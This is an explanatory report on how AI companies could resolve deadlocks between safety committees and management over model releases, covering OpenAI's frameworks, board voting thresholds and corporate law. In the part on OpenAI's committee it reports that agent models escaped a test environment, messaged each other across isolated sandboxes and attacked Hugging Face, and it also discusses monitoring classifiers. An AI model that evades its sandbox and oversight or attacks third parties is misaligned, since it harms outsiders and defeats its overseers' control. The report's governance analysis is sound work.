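# Resolving Deadlock Between AI Safety Committees and Management over Model Releases

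## What a deadlock over a model release is

A deadlock over a model release occurs when a committee with formal power over safety at an AI company refuses to approve a new model's release, the executives still want to release it, and talks between them have failed. A release makes a model available outside the company, either to a few selected customers or to everyone. These disputes mainly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, because the harms people fear most from AI, such as help with building a biological weapon or large automated cyberattacks, become more plausible as capability rises. When talks fail, someone must make the final decision, and the company's charter, a contract or a law may or may not specify who.

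### Who takes part in a release decision

Before a release, researchers at the developer test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Specialists read the results and recommend a course of action. Management, meaning the chief executive and anyone acting for them in release decisions, weighs that advice against launch plans, customers and rivals. The board of directors sits above management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets out one such chain. Test results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

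A body that only advises, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can never be party to a deadlock, because management's decision ends the dispute. Management can consider the group's advice, reject it and release the model without breaking any rule. The advice may still have some influence, because OpenAI's framework requires a written record of the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary, and a record of a rejected warning would be awkward for management after an accident.

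A committee that can delay a release is harder to ignore, and one that can block a release can withhold its consent for good. On paper the gap between those two powers is wide. In practice it depends on who gets to end the delay. If the delay runs out on a fixed date, management need only wait. If it lasts until the committee itself is satisfied, it is a block under a milder name. The wording is slippery in real cases too: OpenAI's board committee started out "making recommendations to the full Board", in the words of OpenAI (2024), then had authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved", according to OpenAI (2025), while its chair spoke of an ability to "request delays" in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

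A safety committee is a body with formal power to block or delay a model release on safety grounds. A block is a formal decision that the company may not release a model yet, or may release it only on certain conditions. Most blocks will probably be conditional, since few committees will want to permanently reject a product that the company has spent months building.

### What is not a deadlock

Most disagreements about safety are settled by discussion, and a delayed release doesn't prove that anyone fought over it. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope, though it did better than earlier models at not giving up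 when a task became difficult (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). This was a real trade-off, and reasonable people could have decided either way. Neither news report describes a committee blocking the release or an executive resisting a block. An outsider can't tell from a delay alone whether management chose it or a committee forced it.

The other case that resembles a deadlock is a release that never reaches the committee. The committee can't block a release it doesn't see, so the rules about which releases count are important. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, any significant change in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates that turn out to have an unexpected jump in capability. Slimmed-down versions of a model that fell below the framework's "High" danger threshold ordinarily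 need no further safety measures. OpenAI gives cases where it is unclear whether a jump was unexpected or a change significant to the Safety Advisory Group. This is sensible, because management could otherwise avoid a deadlock by describing a new model as an update.

Using a model inside the company is also distinct from releasing it. Employees can do harm with a model, and a model can do harm while employees use it, but a committee whose powers cover only releases has no say over internal use. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, mentions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further.

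A deadlock requires a block, a management that does not accept it, and talks that have failed. The deciding body then makes the final decision. It may be the board, an arbitrator, a conciliation board or a regulator. If it lets the release go ahead despite the block, that decision is an override. The deciding body also needs to know which question it is answering, which lawyers call the standard of review. It may decide afresh whether the release is safe enough, or only whether the committee had reasonable grounds for its block. The second question is easier to answer, and the committee will win more often under it.

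### The default rule

The default rule determines what happens to the model while the deciding body considers the dispute. Either the model stays unreleased until the dispute is resolved (a hold), or management may release it in the meantime (permission to release). This rule may well determine the outcome of more disputes than the choice of deciding body does, because both sides consider what will happen if they fail to agree when they bargain.

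Suppose talks break down on a Monday. If the default is to hold the model, management loses revenue and some market position with every further week of argument, while the committee loses very little. Management therefore has reason to offer concessions, such as one more safeguard, a smaller first group of users, or a test by outsiders. If the default is to release, the launch goes ahead on Tuesday. The committee may still win the argument six weeks later, but by then customers have built products on the model and anyone who wanted to misuse it has had six weeks to try. Withdrawing a product is also a bigger thing to ask of a deciding body than postponing one. Because the committee knows all this on Monday, it will settle for less.

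Developers' own accounts support the claim that waiting hurts them. OpenAI said its pause of training and evaluation in September 2026 carried a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in a hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Neither statement includes a figure, and companies have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, but there is little doubt that waiting weakens their competitive position.

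The objection to a hold is that it gives the committee too much power. A committee that loses nothing by objecting may object too often, and if the deciding body is slow, the release stays blocked without a ruling in the committee's favour. One compromise is a hold that lapses after, say, 45 days unless the deciding body extends it. This limits how long a release can be blocked without a ruling, but as the deadline approaches, management benefits from delay and the committee needs a quick decision.

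Another compromise is restricted access, a partial release in which only vetted users may use the model for a period before general release. OpenAI's framework lists a similar measure, "trust-based access", among its safeguards against malicious users. A developer relying on it has to support the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Restricted access gives management some revenue and the committee some evidence, so it is a natural thing to bargain over.

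### When a delay is worth its cost

Whether holding is the better choice in a given case comes down to comparing two costs. Holding is better when

p × H > c × t

Here p is the chance that releasing now causes a harm that the delay would have prevented, H is the cost of that harm in money, c is the cost of one day's delay, and t is the number of days. The left side is the expected harm that the delay avoids, and the right side is the total cost of the delay.

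Suppose a day's delay costs $20 million and the delay lasts 30 days, so the right side is $600 million. If the chance of preventable harm is 1% and the harm is $100 billion, the left side is $1 billion, and the company should hold. With the other figures fixed, holding is the better choice for any p above 0.6%, and at 1% it would be worth waiting up to 50 days. The invented $100 billion figure is on the low side of what OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage".

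The hard part of this calculation is estimating the inputs. Suppose management thinks p is 0.5% and the committee thinks it is 1%. Management's left side is $500 million, less than the $600 million that the delay costs, so it concludes that the company should release. The two sides now disagree only over half a percentage point in the probability of an event that has never happened, and it is hard to see what safety test could settle that.

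The definition of p includes only the harm that the delay would prevent. If the developer does nothing during the 30 days, the same harm occurs 30 days later and p is close to zero. A committee that asks for a delay should therefore be able to say how the time would be used, such as to improve a filter, finish a test, or warn the people who would have to defend against an attack.

Rivals also limit p. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If a dangerous ability will be free to download in about four months, holding back one company's model keeps that ability from bad actors for about that long at most. The delay can be well worthwhile if defenders use the time, but if a single developer holds a model back for very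 long, the extra time adds less and less protection.

The company bears most of the cost of delay, while most of the harm from a release would fall on people outside it. Management could therefore accept every one of the committee's figures and still prefer to release, because the company can't lose more than it is worth, even in a $100 billion disaster. This is the best reason to give a committee real power. However, c should also include what users lose by not having the model, and a committee whose only job is safety has little reason to count that.

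Publishing a model's weights changes the calculation. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Suppose that in the invented example this would prevent four fifths of the damage. H drops to $20 billion, the left side drops to $200 million, and releasing becomes the better choice. If the developer publishes the weights instead, nobody can recall them. H goes back to $100 billion and holding the model becomes the better choice, even though the model and the 1% haven't changed.

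The default rule also matters more when a company publishes weights. If the default is permission to release, a committee's objection has no effect once the files are online, because the deciding body can no longer order a remedy. Even a company that otherwise prefers this default has good reason to make an exception for weights. OpenAI's framework lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new review, so the question at least comes up.

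### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, can be used to judge how quickly a deciding body must act. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days, and the median for the 17 models that led between GPT-4's fall and June 2026 was about seven weeks. A 30-day hold would take up roughly three fifths of that median lead, and a 90-day hold would last nearly twice as long as the lead itself.

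The seven-week figure overstates how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant gains. It also counts cases where a company overtakes its own model, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini and GPT-5 overtook o3-pro.

The index's rate of increase makes a delay look less serious. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 3.5 points every 90 days. A company that waits 90 days therefore falls behind by somewhat less than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about eight points.

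On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The National reported that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not gone far enough by January. Anthropic delayed training, although The National's article opens by calling it a postponed release. The delay was not a deadlock, since management chose it.

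Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The same post concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and concludes that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Shares don't usually rise on news of a costly delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The episode is weak evidence of what a day's delay costs, but better evidence that developers measure delays in weeks. A procedure that takes half a year to settle a deadlock will in most cases outlast the commercial reason for the release.

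### Four methods and an invented case

There are four main ways to settle a deadlock. The full board can override the committee by a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters of the votes. The two sides can go to binding arbitration, where an outsider gives a ruling that both have agreed in advance to accept. They can use a conciliation board modelled on the *Einigungsstelle* of German law, which seats equal numbers from the employer and the works council (the employees' elected body) under a neutral chair who can break a tie. Or they can refer the matter to a regulator. These options can be compared by how quickly they work, whether the people deciding understand the technical evidence, and how likely they are to make overriding the committee routine.

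A hypothetical company has a board of nine directors, three of whom form the safety committee. It has a new frontier model ready. Management offers 30 days of restricted access before general release, the committee demands 90, and talks have failed.

Both sides accept restricted access for the first 30 days, so it can start at once, and the deciding body has a month to deliberate without disadvantaging either side. The default rule takes effect on day 31. If the default is a hold, restricted access continues until the body rules, and the committee gets everything it asked for if that takes 90 days. If the default is permission to release, the model goes to everyone on day 31, so a ruling that takes five weeks comes too late to prevent the release management wanted.

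The calculation also changes slightly, because only the 60 days in between are in dispute. At the invented figure of $20 million a day, they cost $1.2 billion, or somewhat less if the vetted users are paying customers. Against a harm of $100 billion, the committee has to believe that the extra 60 days lower the chance of disaster by at least 1.2 percentage points, while management has to believe that the reduction is smaller.

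## How AI companies settle these disagreements now

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but a release can still be halted by the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. No published document explains how a disagreement with that committee would be settled.

### The chief executive's decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff run automated tests on a new model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose better safeguards if it finds the planned ones too weak. The group is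 meant to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The "OpenAI Leadership" that can reject this advice is the chief executive or a designee, who may accept any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, so the group, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. An adviser who objects too often can therefore lose their seat within a year, without anyone having to overrule their advice.

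Only the board ranks above the chief executive. Its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". But the framework has no deadline for a reversal and no default rule, so management may release a model while the board is still deciding. The framework also does not expressly require leadership to tell the board that it has rejected the group's advice.

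The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework, after hearing from the advisory group. The framework already lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Leadership judges whether OpenAI has met these demanding conditions.

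### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. In July, unreleased OpenAI models had also broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

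The most concrete change was to monitoring. Automated classifiers now sample every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The changes that Constantin describes do not address who decides.

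OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version, so the 2025 text is still the latest known. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, noted in September that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. In early November, the three newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page announced a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model, and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers.

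This has already caused a problem at OpenAI. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a milder response, in which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and held its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI then designated Astra as critical and restarted the largest run on 28 August, with the 2025 framework still in force.

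OpenAI could reply that the measures it adopted for Astra, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, were the safeguards the framework called for. The critics consider those measures improvised. Either way, the closest thing the framework has to an automatic block still depended on a judgement that the framework leaves to the chief executive, subject to the board.

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and with the European Union's code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI under SB 53 if it breaks the rules in this framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If so, OpenAI could drop the group from release decisions without breaching the framework.

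### The committee's power to halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit kept control. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the reorganisation. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return.

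Paragraph 9 makes the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It also commits the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Management therefore can't overturn a block by showing that the model passed its tests, because the committee may consider the tests inadequate or be concerned about something they don't measure.

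The committee also has some protection from commercial pressure. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all of the board's meetings and receives the same information as the board. Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, not the financial interests of stockholders. The same rule applies to the committee's members.

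If directors follow that rule, they have to leave lost profit out of c, the daily cost of delay, when they test whether p × H > c × t. They would count only harm to the mission, such as the benefit that users go without. Management could still argue that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is an argument about the mission even though acting on it would also protect OpenAI's market share. The rule covers directors and committee members but doesn't mention executives, so executives who want the release may keep counting lost profit until the matter reaches the board.

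Suppose the invented company's dispute over restricted access arose at OpenAI. If the advisory group asked for 90 days, the chief executive could choose 30, and that decision would stand unless the board stepped in. The board-level committee could instead require all 90 days, so the model would still be limited to vetted users after day 30.

### If management refused to accept a halt

Neither the framework nor the memorandum contains a procedure for deadlock, and perhaps none is necessary. If the company can't act without the committee's approval, a refusal blocks the release indefinitely by default. This is the most natural reading of the memorandum.

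The contract could change that reading, because it might contain an appeal, a deadline, or a narrow definition of "safety and security". OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and does not appear to have done so since. The attorney general should have a copy, because the memorandum required OpenAI to supply one promptly. It is also unclear what the word "effective" adds or takes away, since a plain approval right would have been easier to write.

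The California Attorney General's memorandum contains a tie-break for disputes over resources, but not for disputes over releases. Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The drafters had therefore considered disagreements between the nonprofit and the company. They may have thought that the committee's power over releases needed no tie-break, or they may have left the question to the contract.

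Paragraph 24 sends disputes under the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a committee at odds with the company's executives has no obvious way to take the dispute there. If OpenAI ignored the committee's order to halt a release, the attorney general could presumably sue once he learned of it, since he agreed to the restructuring in reliance on the committee's authority.

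California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how quickly a state can take an AI company to court. The state sued the OpenAI nonprofit and the company in the same court on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A dispute over a halted release would be simpler than this case, which is about testing and which the state had to investigate before filing, and a judge can issue an emergency order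 within days. Still, four months is more than twice as long as a typical model leads Epoch AI's index.

A real deadlock would more likely end up before the nonprofit's full board. That board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it could make a defiant company obey. It might also be able to reduce the committee's authority. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to that authority, but not his consent. It sets no notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission. Whether the board could overrule its own committee on a single release depends partly on Delaware law.

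The nonprofit's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If the company's board had already sided with management, most of the nonprofit directors would have to reverse their own position to help the committee.

### The committee's record

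Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee has some influence. It also suggests that the committee, unlike the advisory group, can hold up a release by asking questions. But if nobody pushed back, there was no deadlock. Management may have accepted that the committee had the last word, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could tolerate. The critics note that the public lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers. A long delay to an important model would be much stronger evidence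 than a few days' delay to a minor one.

It isn't clear whether the committee played any part in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In the public account, the company's own researchers raised the concerns, which suggests that management made the decision. The committee could still have asked for the delay in private, or management could have delayed the release because it expected the committee to block it.

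The Hugging Face attack is a more worrying case. The models behind it were agents that carried out long tasks on their own. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in supposedly separate test environments had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack came within days.

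Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Its mandate covers model development as well as release, so it probably had the authority to intervene. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

The committee may lack the people to follow such events. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit's board is partly responsible for any shortage, because paragraph 13 lets it make the final decision on what staff it reasonably needs. If the committee has no analysts of its own, it depends on management to tell it which models are dangerous and will rarely be able to disagree.

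Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 could make a deadlock more likely. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so the nonprofit now has a second director with no obligations to the company's board.

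Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He is one of several board members, but someone with these views is less likely to approve a release just because management is in a hurry.

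### A committee that nobody asked

A company can also bypass a safety committee without overriding it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review important releases in advance. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft initially denied this but later confirmed it to The New York Times.

Nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board about the trial, so even an excellent procedure for settling deadlocks would have made no difference. The company probably found it easier to bypass the board because it could think of the trial as a test rather than a release. But once people outside the developer are using a model, it can harm them or help them harm others, even in a test.

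A charter could fix this by making any outside use without the committee's written approval a breach in itself. The company could also require that approval before its engineers switch on outside access, so that skipping the committee would take a deliberate act by someone who knew about the rule.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers keep release decisions closer to management, judging by the frameworks they published in 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026.

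Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, was set up to elect a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. This gives it a great deal of influence over who runs the company but very little over a particular release. If the trustees objected to a launch, they could choose different directors, but the model might be out long before those directors took their seats. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

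Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, leaves these decisions to internal councils. Once a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, it may go on general release only after the responsible governance body has judged the safety case adequate. A council could therefore come very close to blocking a release by withholding its approval. But the councils are part of Google's management structure, and the 2025 framework sets out no appeal from their decisions. A dispute would presumably go up the chain of command until someone senior enough settled it.

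Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, senior leaders read the risk assessment and can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. No separate body can refuse the release, so a deadlock as defined here can't arise.

Of the four companies, only OpenAI clearly had a committee outside management with the power to halt a release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's directors, most of whom sit on both boards, but the trustees have no vote on releases. Google DeepMind's councils review releases but answer to the people who want to launch them.

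### The White House accord

These arrangements may become somewhat more alike. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It calls for internal safety controls, a board committee to oversee them and an outside auditor. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

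The accord isn't legally enforceable, and a company could comply with it by setting up a board committee that only reads reports. A committee can block a release only if the company's own rules give it that power. Bills before Congress could impose firmer duties.

An outside auditor could be important to a part-time committee with no staff, which badly needs information that doesn't come from management. OpenAI has started to arrange outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked this work to its commitments under the accord. The assessors may see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers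 and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

ITPro's account does not describe the assessors as having any say over releases. Their findings could still help a safety committee make its case, since management would find it harder to dismiss a warning from outsiders who had seen the same evidence as its own researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on "oversight and dispute resolution". The company has evidently considered disagreements with its outside assessors, but it has not yet published a procedure for disagreements with its own safety committee.

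## Override by a supermajority of the full board

The full board is the obvious candidate to resolve a deadlock because it already exists, has authority over both the committee and management, and can meet within days. But a committee of directors normally gets its power from the board, and the board can usually take it back. A supermajority requirement therefore protects the committee only if the directors who want the release can't change the requirement.

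### From the block to the vote

A company drafting an override procedure can borrow most of the parts, starting with a duty to give reasons. American universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Federal rules require a board that refuses a study to explain why in writing and let the researcher respond, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A safety committee's reasons should identify the model version, the harm it fears, the evidence, and what would make it lift the block. At the invented company, the committee would have to explain what it expects to learn or fix in the 60 days between management's 30 and its own 90.

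Management then answers in writing and asks the board for an override. The request should go to all nine directors and describe exactly the release management wants. If management could change its plan at the meeting, the committee would be arguing against a proposal it had never analysed.

The next step could use a deadline from German company law. A German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which oversees the managers. Under the German Stock Corporation Act, in juris's English translation, any member of either board can demand a meeting of the supervisory board, which must take place within two weeks of being called. If the chair ignores the demand, the member can call the meeting directly, so a chair who favours one side can't delay it. At the invented company, a request in the first week would lead to a vote by about day 21, before the default rule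 takes effect on day 31.

At the meeting, directors will want to question the researchers who tested the model. Those researchers work for management, so the directors should be able to hear them without executives present. Under the German act, the management board similarly stays away when the company's auditor attends as an expert, unless the supervisory board or its committee thinks the managers' presence is necessary.

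In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, management can't easily avoid the meeting. Under section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a single committee member can force a discussion by refusing to sign.

The resolution should cover one model and one set of release terms, and should lapse if management doesn't use it by a set date. Directors may prefer a compromise, such as 60 days of restricted access. That would still release the model sooner than the committee allowed, so it should need as many votes as any other override. Otherwise a simple majority could approve 31 days as a compromise.

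The board must also record the override. A research board's minutes must show who attended, how many voted each way or abstained, the reasons for refusing a study or demanding changes, and how members resolved disputed points. The German act also requires minutes, but a decision remains valid without them. An AI company's charter should be stricter and let an override take effect only once the directors have recorded their reasons, because after a launch they would be tempted to write reasons that fit what happened.

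### How many votes, and whose

Suppose all three committee members at the invented company vote against an override, so every vote in favour must come from the other six directors. A simple majority of the nine-member board is five votes, so management can lose one of the six. A two-thirds majority is six votes, so management needs all of them. A three-quarters majority is seven votes (6.75 rounded up), which is more than the six directors can cast. On this board, raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters adds only one vote but gives a united committee an absolute veto.

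If each of the six independently favours an override with probability 0.8, the chance that all six do so is 0.8⁶, or about 26.2%. The chance that exactly five do so is 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 39.3%. Management therefore wins about 65.5% of the time under a simple majority, 26.2% under two thirds and never under three quarters.

The company might instead make committee members abstain and require two thirds of the remaining six, or four votes. The chance of exactly four is 15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or about 25%, which brings management's total chance of winning the vote to 90%. Four is also a simple majority of six, so the two-thirds requirement is no stricter than a simple majority.

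| Rule | Votes needed from the six | All six decide independently | Three certain to favour release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of nine | 5 | 66% | 90% |
| Two thirds of nine | 6 | 26% | 51% |
| Three quarters of nine | 7 | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds, committee abstaining | 4 | 90% | 99% |

Whoever drafts the rule can thus raise management's chance from 26% to 90% by deciding who may vote, without changing the required fraction. A reasonable argument for making the committee abstain is that people shouldn't judge appeals against their own decisions. The federal research rules exclude members with a conflicting interest from a review, except to provide information, and the German act stops supervisory board members from voting on a large transaction if they are parties to it or too close to someone who is. But these rules are mainly aimed at people who might gain from the decision, and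 a committee member who thinks a model is dangerous gains nothing personally by holding it back.

The chief executive has a stronger reason to abstain, because they asked for the override and probably own a lot of stock. But barring the chief executive from voting leaves eight voters, and a two-thirds majority of eight is six. Only five of the eight are outside the committee, so the committee has a veto again. A company that bars its chief executive should therefore also lower the threshold, for instance to five votes out of eight. Management would then need all five directors outside the committee, and would get them 33% of the time.

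Absences can also make an override easier. Delaware's default rule counts only the directors who attend, provided a majority of the board is there, so five of the nine could hold a meeting and three could carry the vote. If the charter requires two thirds of those present and two committee members miss the meeting, five votes are enough and management's chance goes back up to 66%. Directors can attend by phone, so absences should be rare, but someone might still be on a plane when a meeting is called at a few hours' notice. Requiring two thirds of all nine seats solves this, because an absence then has the same effect as a vote against.

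The assumption that directors decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the chief executive is one of the six and two of the others always vote with the chief executive. Management then has three certain votes and needs to persuade only the other three. The chance of an override under two thirds of nine nearly doubles, to 51% (last column of the table).

Directors can also vote alike because they have read the same briefing. In the extreme case, where all six always vote the same way and favour release with probability 0.8, management wins 80% of the time under both a simple majority and a two-thirds rule. The higher threshold then gives no extra protection, because whenever five of them vote for release, the sixth does too.

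### Why the charter has to contain the rule

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the company, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Section 141(b) lets the board act by ordinary majority vote, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require a larger one. Section 141(c) lets the board create committees and give them nearly all of its powers, to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws provide.

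Nothing in these subsections protects a committee from the board that created it. A board that set up its safety committee by ordinary resolution can presumably narrow the committee's powers or dissolve it the same way. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide on an incorporation service's website, states that the full board can overrule an executive committee. The guide is a weak authority, but the statute supports the same reading.

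Suppose management at the invented company has five of the nine votes, and the resolution that created the committee requires six for an override. The override fails with five votes in favor and four against. One of the five then moves to dissolve the committee, which needs only a simple majority, and the motion passes by the same vote. In practice, management therefore needs a simple majority rather than two thirds, and its chance of prevailing is 66%.

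The charter can close this gap. Section 141(a) allows it to assign powers that the board would otherwise hold, and section 141(b) allows it to require more than a majority. It should therefore establish the committee, its power to block and the override threshold, and require the same supermajority to change any of them. Amending a Delaware charter normally requires a stockholder vote, so five directors couldn't do it alone. Putting the rule in the bylaws would protect it less, because many companies let their boards amend them. A statute would be stronger than either, since no vote inside the company could change it.

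OpenAI's safety committee may have this weakness. Not For Private Gain mentions an unpublished "Unanimous Written Consent" in which the nonprofit's board set out the scope of the committee's authority. A written consent has the same legal standing as a vote at a meeting, and section 141(j) applies Delaware's default rules to nonprofits unless their charters provide otherwise. A later majority of the nonprofit's board might therefore be able to rewrite the document, unless the committee's contract with the company prevents this.

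### Other ways round the threshold

A board can also keep the committee but replace its members. If five directors can replace two of the three members, the new committee can lift the block by two votes to one, and the company would have no override on record. The charter could prevent this by giving members fixed terms and forbidding membership changes during a dispute.

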